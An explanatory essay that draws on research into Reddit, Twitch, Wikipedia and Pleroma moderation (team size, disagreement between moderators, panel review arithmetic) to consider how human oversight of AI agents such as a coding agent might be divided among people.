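# Lessons from online community moderation for dividing human oversight of AI agents

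## What do moderators do, and what do the overseers of AI agents do?

Moderators keep an online community usable by deciding who may take part, which contributions stay up and how members may treat one another. They are people, usually unpaid, with the power to remove content or exclude members, and on many large sites volunteers do most of the work. Much of the research concerns Reddit and Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write. Reddit is a US site made up of separate discussion communities called subreddits, and in March 2026 it counted more than 100,000 active communities and 127 million daily users. Some of the research concerns Twitch, where viewers chat alongside a live video.

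Overseeing AI agents is a newer job. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited supervision. An overseer is a person with some power to permit, watch, stop or correct an agent. Like moderators, overseers are responsible for far more actions than they could check one by one.

### One reported post

Suppose a member of a cycling subreddit posts a glowing review of a repair shop without mentioning that they own it. The subreddit's rules forbid self-promotion. Another member recognises the name, presses the report button and picks the rule the post seems to break. The post normally stays visible while it waits in the moderation queue, the list of items that need a moderator's decision.

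Posts also reach the queue without any report. AutoModerator, a program that Reddit supplies and each subreddit's moderators configure, checks new posts for patterns the moderators have chosen, such as a list of shop names, and can either flag a match or hold it back from view. Reddit's own spam detection does similar work across the whole site. The queue is the only place where moderators can systematically review what AutoModerator catches (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025, *Think about it like you're a firefighter*). Moderators therefore make two kinds of decision in the same queue: whether to take down a reported post that people are already reading, and whether to let anyone read a held post.

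Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 moderators, who between them ran 408 subreddits. All but four used the queue, where a moderator can approve a post, remove it, mark it as spam, lock its comments or ignore further reports about it. Most respondents said they regularly left the queue before deciding, to read the surrounding conversation or look up the author's history. In the cycling case the history matters a good deal, since one link from a long-standing member looks different from the tenth link by an account that posts nothing else. But one moderator, whose queue usually held under 150 items, called it trivial to clear in under ten minutes, which for 150 items is about four seconds each. The researchers found their respondents through forums where moderators discuss moderating, so the sample probably leans towards keen moderators, and the survey shows the range of habits better than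 how common each one is.

When a moderator removes a post, its author may not be told why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver et al., 2019) examines the explanations that accompany removals, using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Its starting point is that many authors never get an explanation. Some aren't even notified of the removal. In October 2026, Reddit began testing an automatic message to people whose posts a moderator had removed by hand without stating a reason, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's changelog. The message links to the post but doesn't give a reason for the removal.

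An author who objects to a moderator's decision can write to "modmail", an inbox that all of a subreddit's moderators share. The appeal goes back to the team that made the decision, and possibly to the same person. For *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (2016), Matias spent four months in 2015 observing and interviewing Reddit moderators, and found that complaints sent to modmail often included arguments about policy, as well as slurs and threats of violence. Only Reddit itself can overrule the team. Its terms of service give it the right to overturn any moderator's decision, but no obligation to do so.

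Most removals involve less human attention than this one. Reddit reports that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, 68.6% of them through automated tools such as AutoModerator. Moderators removed the other roughly 25 million by hand.

### Members, moderators and platform staff

Online community moderation involves three layers of authority. Members have the least formal power, but they spot much of the misbehaviour. They report posts, vote them up or down and tell each other off. Seering, Wang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 56 volunteer moderators on Twitch, Reddit and Facebook for *Moderator Engagement and Community Development in the Age of Algorithms*. The Reddit and Facebook moderators called members' reports the easiest way to find misbehaviour. On Twitch, reports went to the company rather than to the channel's own moderators, so viewers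 tended to call for help in the chat.

Moderators write and enforce their community's rules. They also have a hierarchy. On Reddit, moderators can remove those more junior than themselves, which puts the head moderator, who is the most senior, in a strong position.

Platform staff are the paid employees of the company that hosts the communities. Reddit's staff enforce a sitewide content policy that no subreddit's rules may contradict, and its terms allow them to dismiss a moderator "for any reason or no reason". They seldom get involved in ordinary disputes. In the same six months as those 81 million removals, staff investigated and acted on 878 reports under the moderator code of conduct. Nearly all of the Reddit and Facebook moderators whom Seering and colleagues interviewed reported little or no contact with staff, and one doubted that the company knew the group existed.

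How a person becomes a moderator depends on the site. On Reddit, the founder of a subreddit starts out in charge, and after that the existing moderators appoint new ones. Some teams ask a friend or a helpful regular. Others take applications, and Matias describes one popular subreddit that received 600 and interviewed from a shortlist of 60. A few subreddits hold elections, although Reddit's software has no built-in way to hold them and the moderators usually vet the candidates. On Twitch, the channel's owner, normally the streamer on camera, has the final say over everything, including who moderates. Moderators get little training. More than two thirds of those in the study by Seering and colleagues learned by absorbing the community's values and trying things out.

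On Wikipedia, the wider community chooses the administrators, who are the site's nearest equivalent to moderators. They are volunteer editors with extra powers such as blocking users and deleting pages. (On Reddit, "admins" are employees.) A candidate can make an open request, which other editors discuss and vote on publicly for seven days. Wikipedia tested a second route, election by secret ballot, in October 2024, and its administrator elections page describes this route as permanent from early 2025. Elections take place about every five months, with five days of discussion followed by a week of voting. Wikipedia's July 2025 administrator elections page records that candidates in that round needed at least 70% support and at least 20 supporting votes. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2024), from Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported on a recall procedure under which the community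 can require an administrator to pass a new request or lose the post. A separate elected panel of volunteers, the Arbitration Committee, issues binding rulings on administrators' misconduct.

### Four ways to vary a decision

In *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann describes four basic techniques that moderators use: they exclude people, require money or effort to take part, organise content by deleting, ranking or labelling it, and shape the group's norms. They can apply each technique by hand or automatically, openly or in secret, before or after the fact, and centrally or in a distributed way. These four choices are independent, so each technique comes in sixteen versions.

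Choosing between people and software mostly means weighing cost against quality. Software takes effort to set up, but each additional case then costs almost nothing. It suits questions with definite answers, such as how many messages an account has sent today, and it judges tone badly. It also fails differently from a person, because a bad rule gives the wrong result in every matching case at once. Grimmelmann and Sobel's *No Mods, No Masters* describes as a mirage some technologists' hope of eliminating human discretion by writing a community's rules into unchangeable code.

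Moderators can publish what they removed and why, publish only what they removed, or publish nothing. Publishing more takes extra work and can help people who abuse the site. A spam filter, for example, works partly because spammers do not know its details. But secrecy also leaves honest authors guessing and feeds suspicions of censorship.

Under prior approval, a person or a program checks a post or an action before it takes effect, while under later review the check comes afterwards. Prior approval applies one standard to everything and can prevent harm, but it delays every item, including the great majority that are harmless. Later review lets reviewers concentrate on cases where a complaint or an alarm suggests a problem, but the harm may already have happened, and some of it may be impossible to repair. *Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023) recasts the debate over online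 speech around a similar contrast between prevention, which it regards as a form of censorship, and punishment after the event. Later review is broader than punishment, though, because it also includes a moderator restoring a post that AutoModerator removed by mistake.

Many systems combine prior approval with later review. According to Releasebot, in September 2026 Reddit began delaying reply notifications by a few seconds in communities with content filters switched on, so that the filters could run before the recipient saw anything. The software approves replies first, with later review by people.

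Grimmelmann's remaining distinction is between central decisions, which bind the whole community, and distributed ones, which affect only part of it, as when each reader blocks the accounts he or she dislikes. Central control gives consistency and a single checkpoint, but if that checkpoint fails, everybody is exposed. Distributed control draws on local knowledge and tolerates disagreement. A team of ten moderators in one subreddit fits neither description neatly, because any one of them can remove content for everyone. The scheme doesn't specify how many of the ten should have to agree.

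### One risky command

Suppose a programmer at a company asks a coding agent to find out why a program no longer builds. The agent finds that the disk is full and drafts a command to delete a large folder of what look like old temporary files. The folder also contains the only copy of some test data.

Before the command runs, permission software checks it against a set of rules. Reading a file might be allowed automatically, while some commands are forbidden outright. Deletion often falls in between, so the agent pauses until the programmer approves or refuses the command. This is prior approval, and it depends on the programmer reading the command properly. People who face many such requests may scrutinise each one less, which is called approval fatigue. If the programmer approves, the agent deletes the files and a log records the command. Any checking after that is later review, such as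 when a colleague notices the missing data, reads the log and looks for a backup.

The programmer is the user here, and the overseer closest to the action. Others could also have changed the outcome. The deploying organisation, here the employer, decides which machines and passwords the agent can reach and which commands need approval. It could have confined the agent to a copy of the files, where a mistaken deletion would have left the originals intact. The developer, the company that built the agent, shapes its behaviour in training, sets the default permission rules and can suspend a customer's account. It has less control if the customer runs a downloaded model on its own computers. A regulator will almost certainly never see the command, but it can set requirements for products, investigate serious incidents and, where the law allows, order a company to withdraw a system.

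### Seven powers

Oversight authority in both stories consists of several powers, which different people can hold. The right-hand column below shows a common arrangement for a coding agent at a company, though this varies by product and employer.

| Power | What it means | In a subreddit | In a typical agent deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Deciding in advance what is allowed | Moderators, within the platform staff's sitewide policy | Developer and deploying organisation, within the law; the user adds instructions |
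| Permitting | Letting a particular action take effect | Software for most posts; any moderator for held ones | Permission software for routine actions; the user for the rest |
| Watching | Seeing conduct soon enough to respond | Members, moderators and software | The user on screen; the organisation through logs; sometimes the developer |
| Stopping | Halting conduct or shutting out whoever is responsible | Any moderator, by a lock or a ban; platform staff | The user; the organisation; the developer; in serious cases a regulator |
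| Undoing | Reversing what has already happened | Any moderator; platform staff if they choose | The user or the organisation, where a backup exists |
| Hearing appeals | Reconsidering a decision when someone objects | The same moderators; platform staff if they choose | Often nobody in particular |
| Appointing or removing overseers | Deciding who holds the other powers | Sitting moderators appoint; senior moderators and platform staff remove | The deploying organisation, through its access settings |

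In many subreddits, a single moderator can exercise the first six of these powers over the same post: write the rule, release the post from the queue, watch the thread, lock it, remove the post and answer the author's complaint. The head moderator also has the seventh. The programmer in the other story acts alone in permitting, watching and stopping the agent, but works under rules that other people wrote.

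Other arrangements are possible. A company could let any employee halt an agent but require two to restart it, or leave routine permissions to software and send every appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision. Which of the seven powers should one person hold, which should several people share, and which can software exercise? Online communities have tried different answers for decades, mostly without controlled experiments, and it is a separate question how far their experience applies to AI agents.

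## Does a team moderate better than one person?

A bigger team might decide more cases correctly, reach them sooner, keep watch for more of the day or leave members happier with their moderators. Researchers have measured member satisfaction on a large scale, but speed and coverage only patchily and correctness hardly at all.

There also appears to be no study that directly compares communities with one moderator to similar communities with a team, and no experiment that randomly adds moderators to some communities. Some research designs rule out the comparison. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, for example, limited their survey to subreddits with at least two human moderators. Any answer therefore has to come from indirect evidence, much of it about how the benefit changes as teams grow.

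### None, one or several

People seem more willing to take part in online communities that are moderated. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), which concerns the opinions people keep to themselves online, summarises two earlier comparisons. Wadden and colleagues found that people discussing mental health were more likely to post in moderated spaces, and more willing to share messages that made them vulnerable. Wise and colleagues found that people were more willing to participate in a political community if it was moderated. This may be because members worry less about personal attacks when someone is there to remove them. Neither result shows how many moderators a community needs, because a space counts as moderated whether it has one moderator or thirty.

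The nearest thing to a comparison between one person and several comes from Pleroma, software for running small social networks that resemble Twitter. Operators run the servers and can appoint moderators, and users on different servers can follow one another. An operator who objects to content from another server can restrict or block that whole server. *Will Admins Cope?* (Anaobi, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,740 Pleroma servers for ten months from December 2020. Among the servers that published how many operators they had, 71.6% had only one.

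Servers with extra moderators were about twice as likely to have restricted other servers through Pleroma's main tool for doing so (62%, compared with 30% of servers without them). But they acted only slightly sooner, restricting another server an average of 103 days after first contact with it, compared with 111 days for the rest.

This comparison probably favours teams, because Anaobi and colleagues did not adjust it for server size. A busy server encounters more troublesome servers, so its operator has more to block and more reason to recruit help. Servers that gained operators during the study, for instance, ran 1.5 times as many policies as other servers, but they were also targeted by about four times as many. Some servers without extra moderators may have had several operators, so the study may not strictly compare one person with a team. The number of blocks also doesn't show whether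 they were justified.

### Workload and members' opinions

The largest body of evidence concerns what members say about their moderators. For *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) collected 1.89 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2020 to June 2021, in which ordinary members of 8,477 subreddits discussed their own moderators.

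Software searched the comments for words such as "mods", and a language model then discarded irrelevant uses, such as talk of modified video games. A second model, which the researchers had trained on labelled examples, classified the remaining comments by their attitude to the moderators. About 9% were positive, 40% negative and 51% neutral. On a test set, this model was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 89.0% for expert human labellers. With so many comments, random mistakes mostly blur the differences between subreddits. Mistakes concentrated in particular communities would do more harm, for instance if the model often misread the sarcasm in meme communities.

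Weld and colleagues then divided each subreddit's daily posts and comments by its number of moderators, as a rough measure of workload. The positive share of talk about moderators was 2.5 times as high in subreddits with fewer than five items a day per moderator as in those with more than 100. Praise and criticism were about equal in the low-workload group, which is rare on Reddit. The analysis covers only the 5,282 subreddits with at least one positive, one neutral and one negative comment. That rule keeps the percentages meaningful but excludes quiet communities where nobody complained.

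Communities with light workloads also differ from the others in other ways, most obviously in size. In the smallest subreddits, with fewer than ten items a day, talk about moderators was six times as positive as in the largest, with more than 10,000. To separate the effect of workload from those of size and topic, Weld and colleagues used inverse probability weighting. This method uses a community's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have the workload it had, then weights the community by one divided by that probability. A large subreddit with an estimated 10% chance of having its light workload would count ten times, while a small one with a 90% chance would count about 1.1 times. If the weighting works, the workload groups end up alike in every other measured characteristic.

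The weighting only partly made the groups comparable. The researchers treat groups as comparable when they are within 0.25 standard deviations of the overall average. After weighting, the subreddits with the heaviest workloads were still 0.48 standard deviations above the average in total volume of content, and those with the lightest were 0.18 below it. These figures come from the researchers' own table, but in the text they report that the weighting succeeded on every characteristic closely related to workload.

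Part of the difficulty is that few subreddits of the same size can be compared across the lightest and heaviest groups, and weighting cannot create more. A subreddit with 200 items a day falls into the lightest group only if it has more than 40 moderators, and into the heaviest only if it has one. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey, only 3% of subreddits had more than 30 moderators. At 10,000 items a day, the lightest group would require more than 2,000. The adjusted results differed little from the unadjusted ones, which Weld and colleagues take as a sign that size and topic matter only moderately. But the adjustment left so much of the size difference in place that this is weak evidence. Some of the 2.5-fold gap probably exists because small communities are friendlier.

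The workload figure is approximate because it assumes that every listed moderator does an equal share. In a team of twenty, four people may do nearly all the work, and Reddit does not publish who is active.

Members' opinions are also a poor guide to whether moderators decide correctly. Outside news communities, 33% of the discussion of moderators was negative in subreddits that removed 2% to 3% of their content, compared with 26% in those that removed 1% or less. Members may have been objecting to bad removals or to correct removals of posts they liked, and a classifier that records only their attitude doesn't distinguish between the two.

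### One more moderator

Weld and colleagues also compared talk about moderators in the four weeks before and after a subreddit appointed a new one. On average, a larger share of the talk was positive after the appointment, and a smaller share was negative. The improvement was much larger in teams with fewer than four moderators than in bigger ones. In teams with more than 15, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

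Dividing the work equally would produce roughly this pattern, since the second moderator would cut each person's load by half, the fifth by 20% and the twentieth by 5%. Returns can therefore diminish even if later recruits work just as hard and large teams function well. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, at least in the largest teams. Of the people who joined teams of more than 100, 94% had moderated for at least two years, while 74% of those who joined teams of fewer than ten had never moderated before.

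The gain in small teams may be partly due to when moderators were added. A struggling moderator may recruit help when complaints are at their worst, and they tend to subside from that point anyway. Ruling this out would require a comparison with similar subreddits that were struggling but appointed nobody. Weld and colleagues mainly compared one kind of newcomer with another, so their study is better evidence about whom to appoint than about whether to appoint anyone.

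The results favour appointing people who take part. When new moderators had been active both in the subreddit and elsewhere on Reddit before joining the team, and stayed active in the subreddit afterwards, the positive share rose by 2.5 percentage points. It fell by 0.5 points when new moderators did none of these things. Cause and effect may run both ways, since moderators whom members welcome have more reason to keep posting. Opinion became more divided after publicly advertised appointments, with the positive share rising by 2.7 points and the negative share by 3.0.

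The moderators' backgrounds also matter. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) simulates teams of 20 with different members and calculates how much of the toxicity perceived by each group of users a team would remove. Raising a group's share of the team disproportionately reduced the toxicity that group perceived. Teams that served men well often left up comments that women found toxic. This suggests that twenty similar people could protect a community less evenly than a smaller, mixed team, although the simulation doesn't test that directly.

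### How teams share the work

Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, interviewed 40 volunteer moderators on Twitch about working as a team. Moderating Twitch is demanding because chat moves in real time while the streamer, who has the final say, is busy performing. Some channels therefore have a head moderator who knows the streamer's preferences, writes guides for the others and answers their questions. In one channel, the streamer worked out the rules with three trusted moderators before consulting the rest. Many teams have no clear ranks below the streamer, and whoever sees a problem first deals with it.

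Keeping a chat moderated at all hours takes more people than are on duty at any one time. One moderator described being alone in a chat at 3 a.m. and having to wait for a colleague to appear before going to bed. Another explained that large channels keep two moderators on duty at all times by recruiting nine: three on the US west coast, three on the east coast and three in Europe. Recruits don't always help, because some moderate several channels and give priority to the others.

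Written records partly make up for moderators' absences. Most teams use a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, where moderators warn each other about suspicious viewers and catch up on what they missed. Some also log every penalty or keep a shared list of people who have caused trouble. A moderator who half-recognises a name can search the records and find that this is the viewer's third offence, even if other moderators handled the first two.

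Moderators also consult each other about difficult decisions. Several of the moderators Cai and Wohn interviewed wanted a second opinion, or the team's agreement, before taking a severe step. On Reddit, 58% of Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's respondents said they consulted colleagues while reviewing reports, and 38% said they did not. Some skipped reports they were unsure about and left them for a more experienced moderator, sometimes without a note. This informal escalation, or passing a decision to someone with more time or authority, makes good use of experience, but even a team of ten depends on one person's availability if it sends that person every difficult case. One head moderator on Twitch had prepared for his absence by giving a deputy the same permissions, and thought the channel could manage for months without him.

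More people also get in each other's way. Nearly three quarters of Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's respondents had experienced a "collision", in which two moderators work on the same report at once. Most called collisions rare or occasional. Many of those who had them frequently were on large teams on large subreddits, and one complained that duplicating work wasted time when the queue already had a backlog. Another usually noticed a collision only when trying to ban someone a colleague had already banned. Reddit shows which moderators are active in the queue, but this respondent thought the signals were too subtle and unreliable to bother with. To avoid collisions, others refreshed the page often or started from the opposite end of the queue.

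Most collisions only duplicate effort. But sometimes one moderator removes a post that another is trying to approve, and the team has to settle the matter afterwards. One respondent used such cases to train new moderators, and occasionally changed his or her own practice as a result. On Twitch, where everyone watches the same chat, moderators can often spot a duplicate or conflicting penalty at once and reverse it. They also told Cai and Wohn that they try to get along, because open quarrels harm the channel, and conflict with colleagues is one reason moderators quit.

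To avoid crowding, many Twitch moderators stop watching closely and do something else when two or three colleagues are already active. They come back if a colleague asks for help, as when a "raid" brings a sudden crowd of viewers from another channel, so a fifth moderator on an ordinary evening is mostly a reserve. For a big event, such as an appearance on Twitch's front page, a team may arrange for three or four to attend. Cai and Wohn could not measure how team size affects performance, but their interviews suggest that large teams need more deliberate organisation.

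### The second, fifth and twentieth moderator

The second moderator probably adds more than any later one. Besides halving the work, a second person can cover while the first sleeps, give an opinion on a hard case and reverse a mistake. A member who appeals a decision may also reach someone other than the person who made it. Weld and colleagues' finding of large gains in teams of fewer than four is consistent with this, but it concerns members' opinions over a few weeks. Little research has measured whether two moderators make more correct decisions than one.

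Adding a fifth moderator to a team of four cuts each person's share of the work by a fifth at most. The main benefit is likely to be coverage, if the newcomer is awake when the other four are not. Members' opinion of the moderation seems to improve less than it did with earlier additions. The existing four also need to keep good enough records for the newcomer to apply the rules as they do.

Once a team has nineteen moderators, adding an average recruit makes no detectable difference to what members say about it, though the recruit may still fill a gap in the rota or notice abuse that the others overlook. Diminishing returns apply only partly in a community with a permanent backlog. There, a volunteer with five hours a week can clear roughly the same number of reports whether they are the second moderator or the twentieth, as long as collisions with other moderators don't use up that time.

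Little of this applies directly to overseeing AI agents, and the opinion data hardly applies at all, because pleasing a community's members is not an overseer's main task. Experiments on pairs of people monitoring machines provide better evidence about accuracy. The lesson about coverage seems more applicable. If a company gives twenty employees the power to halt an agent that runs overnight, there may still be nobody watching at 3 a.m., because all twenty are asleep or each assumes that someone else is on duty. The Twitch teams dealt with this by agreeing who would be present and handing over before they left, and a company could do the same with far fewer than twenty people.

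## How often do moderators disagree, and which cases need several of them?

When researchers show the same comments to two moderators from one team, the two disagree on between one in seven and one in four of them. In everyday work, moderators seem to overturn each other less often, probably because few decisions get reviewed.

### Disputes in the moderation logs

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of everyday disagreement, analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits. The logs record who took each of 4,272,178 approvals and removals, which covered about 3.7 million comments. People took 55.9% of these actions and software took the rest. The study counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on it. For example, AutoModerator might remove a comment before one person restores it and another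 removes it again.

Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of the actions but a smaller share of the cases, because every disputed case involves at least two actions, while many undisputed ones involve only one. The 578,251 actions in disputed cases can have come from at most about 289,000 comments, just under 8% of the total. Alipour and colleagues also describe the 13.54% as one in seven cases, which overstates the share of cases.

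Even 8% may be high for Reddit as a whole. Subreddits have to volunteer to publish their logs, and most of those in the sample are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The researchers also chose only subreddits with at least 250 disputes that ended in removal and 250 that ended in approval. They discarded data from after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because language models might have changed moderation. The figures therefore describe teams that worked with keyword filters and other simple bots.

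### Software removes, people restore

Most of the disputes seem to have started with bots. Alipour and colleagues found that a bot acted first and a person acted last in 87.00% of them, while a person acted both first and last in 7.79%. The rest ended with a bot, and the researchers attributed most of those to faulty settings.

Elsewhere they report that 53.86% of disputes involved only people, which is hard to square with the first set of figures. That figure might be a share of actions rather than disputes, but then a dispute between people would have to involve about fourteen times as many actions as one that included a bot. The share of disputes that included a bot could therefore be anywhere from just under half to more than nine in ten.

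When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95.49% of the time, while people who acted first approved the comment 68.67% of the time. Many of the bots' mistakes came from crude keyword matching. One subreddit banned transgender topics, and its filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the word contains "tren". In another, a racism filter removed a comment by someone who jokingly called themselves a "europoor" while discussing body fat.

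Alipour and colleagues call this pattern overmoderation by bots. The term fits the "entrenched" comment, but some moderators deliberately set software to hold anything doubtful until a person reviews it. One community in the sample filtered every comment by default because its moderators feared that Reddit's staff would intervene. When a moderator there approves a held comment, the log records a reversal even though the system is working as the team intended.

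An undisputed removal isn't necessarily a good one either. In the political subreddits, filters removed comments for words such as "idiot" even when commenters were describing themselves, and moderators rarely restored those comments. The moderators may have agreed with the filter or never reviewed the removals.

### What people disagree about

Moderators gave a usable reason for their actions on only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments. In almost 40% of cases, the comment was logged because someone had put its whole thread under review, and the researchers excluded those when they compared subjects. Among the remaining comments, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit go to another as a group to disrupt it, were also more common among disputed cases. So were comments about suicide, which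 made up 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones.

Moderators disagreed less often about spam, bare links and formatting. They can check whether a title is too long by counting its characters, but to recognise trolling they have to judge what the author meant. Complaints about moderators were another recurring subject of dispute, and in those cases the team is judging criticism of its own work.

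In 11,587 pairs of opposing actions by human moderators, the person who reversed the decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer than the person who made it (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). The researchers could find joining dates for only 465 of the 783 human moderators. They interpret the gap as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but newer moderators may also hesitate to overrule someone who can remove them from the team, and senior ones may do more checking. The gap is small given that moderators have often served for years, and the more senior moderator wasn't necessarily right.

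Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to approve or remove comments from a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, and compared their answers with the last action in the log. The score, macro-F1, measures accuracy on removals and approvals separately and averages the two, so a model can't do well by approving everything. Tossing a coin scores about 0.5 when half the comments are removed and half approved. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on undisputed decisions by people, and almost as well on disputes that involved a bot. On disputes between people, they scored between 0.39 and 0.52.

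They did about equally badly, scoring between 0.38 and 0.51, on undisputed decisions that involved bots. Some of those removals may have been unnoticed mistakes. Others probably had causes outside the text, such as a rule against new accounts.

The researchers also measured how much a comment's text helps to predict the final decision on it. They trained a smaller language model on the log and compared the probability it gave to that decision with and without the comment's text. If the text raises the probability from 50% to 80%, the comment scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68. A negative score, such as −1.32 for a drop from 50% to 20%, means the text was misleading. Comments that human moderators disagreed about scored lower than those they decided without dispute, at almost every point in the distribution. One of the most misleading comments, which a moderator eventually removed, was a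 cheerful remark by someone who was "currently buying in my downtime at work".

In the abstract of the published version, Alipour and colleagues conclude that these cases are inherently harder and that improving the models is "unpromising", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. The models were given the comment and the subreddit's description and rules, but not the surrounding conversation or the commenter's history, which moderators often consult. Several of the models were small, and the newest with a stated version dates from August 2025. The scoring also limits how well any model could do, because when two moderators disagree, whichever action came last in the log counts as the right answer.

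### Two moderators, one comment

The logs don't show disagreements that nobody noticed. One moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, said that colleagues are "very rarely" aware of a decision someone else has made. The interview appears in *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a system for sharing difficult cases. To find these disagreements, researchers have to ask several moderators to judge the same comments separately. Koshy, Choi and colleagues knew of only two studies that had done so.

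In *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse*, Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019) asked moderators to judge comments from a science forum. According to the Venire paper, two moderators judged each of 222 comments and disagreed on 23% of them.

A raw rate like this is hard to interpret, because people agree some of the time by luck. Two moderators who each remove 10% of comments at random will agree on 82% of them: both approve 81% and both remove 1%. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

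kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so the two random moderators would score 0 despite agreeing on 82% of comments. The science moderators scored 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group chose each verdict and so works when different people judge different items. Their observed agreement was 77%, and a kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 57%. They therefore achieved 20 of the 43 percentage points of agreement available above chance.

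The other study is *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023). Four of the subreddit's 19 moderators reviewed 134 comments, with two moderators judging each one. The paper gives the disagreement rate as 14% in its results and 16% in its discussion, and the later Venire paper gives it as both 13% and 16%. The 14% figure is probably the safest, since it appears with the analysis. The difference hardly matters, because the gap between 13% and 16% is only four comments, and the margin of error on a sample this small is about six percentage points either way.

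Neither study measures how often moderators would disagree about an ordinary day's queue. The r/ChangeMyView researchers deliberately mixed comments that had been handled differently in moderation, including some that members had reported under one rule and moderators had removed under another. The four moderators disagreed with the original decisions 26% of the time, more often than with each other, possibly because whoever made the original decision could look up the commenter's history, while the survey showed only the comment, the one it replied to and the original post.

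People also disagree less when they review a decision than when they judge the case independently. On Slashdot, a technology news site, moderators rated each other's past decisions, and Koshy and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of those ratings were "fair". A reviewer can call a decision fair without being sure they would have made it. A second opinion is therefore more informative if the person giving it hasn't seen the first.

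### When is a second opinion worth the time?

One response to disagreement is panel review, in which several moderators vote on a case. No team has time to do this for every case, and the arithmetic shows that saving panels for the hardest cases is not obviously the best use of them.

Suppose a team has 1,000 cases, each with a right answer. Each reviewer is right 95% of the time on the 700 easy cases and 60% of the time on the 300 hard ones. These numbers are invented, but they give a plausible amount of disagreement, since two independent reviewers would disagree on 21% of the cases. One reviewer working alone would make 155 errors, 35 on the easy cases and 120 on the hard ones.

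Now suppose that a second person reviews a case and a third breaks the tie if the first two disagree. The first decision changes only if both of the others oppose it. Let p be the chance that each reviewer is right. The panel corrects a wrong decision with probability (1 − p) × p², and spoils a right one with probability p × (1 − p)². Subtracting the second from the first gives the errors prevented per case:

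p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

Each case needs one extra review, plus another if the first two people disagree, which makes 1 + 2p(1 − p) on average.

For the hard cases, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048 errors prevented per case. Panels on all 300 would prevent about 14 errors and require 444 extra reviews. They would correct about 43 wrong decisions but overturn about 29 right ones, because two people who are each wrong 40% of the time will often outvote a colleague who was right. For the easy cases, the figure is slightly lower, at 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.043, but there are more easy cases and fewer of them need a tie-break. Panels on all 700 would prevent about 30 errors and require 767 extra reviews. That is one error prevented for every 26 extra reviews, compared with one for every 31 on the hard cases.

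The comparison depends on how often reviewers are right on the hard cases. A panel helps most when each reviewer is right about 79% of the time. At 50% it doesn't help, and below that it adds errors. If reviewers were right on 70% of the hard cases instead of 60%, panels would prevent 25 errors there with 426 extra reviews, clearly more errors per extra review than on the easy cases. Some errors also matter more than others, so a team might reasonably spend more time on a comment about suicide than the error count alone would justify.

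### Rechecking the odd decision out

Both of these policies choose cases before anyone has decided them. After the first reviewer decides, the team can look for decisions that seem out of line with what most of its members would have done. An easy case that one moderator got wrong is ideal for a second review, because almost any other moderator will correct it.

This is the most effective of the methods that Koshy and colleagues tested for Venire, which takes its name from the old legal order to summon a jury. The system works in four steps:

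1. A language model learns from the moderation log how each moderator tends to decide. It reads a comment together with a moderator's identity, and predicts that person's vote. A log usually contains only one decision per comment, so the model can't learn directly from examples of disagreement.
2. For a new comment, the model predicts every moderator's vote. From these it calculates the share of the team that would remove the comment and the chance that two random members would disagree.
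3. The system ranks cases for panel review. The best ranking put first the cases where the decision already made was furthest from the predicted majority. If a moderator approves a comment that the model expects 90% of the team to remove, the case goes near the top.
4. A second person votes on each chosen case, and a third breaks the tie if the first two disagree.

The same 1,000 cases show why this helps. Suppose a model predicts the right answer in 80% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. It will contradict the first reviewer in 305 cases. On the easy cases, it will catch 28 of the 35 wrong decisions and raise 133 false alarms, nearly all of which the panel will dismiss after one extra review. On the hard cases, the model is no more accurate than a single reviewer, but checking only the 144 decisions it contradicts prevents as many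 errors as checking all 300.

| Cases sent to a panel | Extra reviews | Errors prevented | Reviews per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 hard cases | 444 | 14 | 31 |
| All 700 easy cases | 767 | 30 | 26 |
| All 1,000 cases | 1,211 | 44 | 27 |
| The 305 decisions that the model contradicts | 410 | 39 | 10 |

Koshy and colleagues tested the idea in two simulations, neither of which used real moderators' votes. The first used 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board. Five people had rated each comment's toxicity. The researchers picked one rating at random as the first decision, sent some cases to a simulated panel and checked how often the result matched the majority of all five raters. Sending just over 30% of cases to panels by the predicted-majority rule was nearly as good as sending every case.

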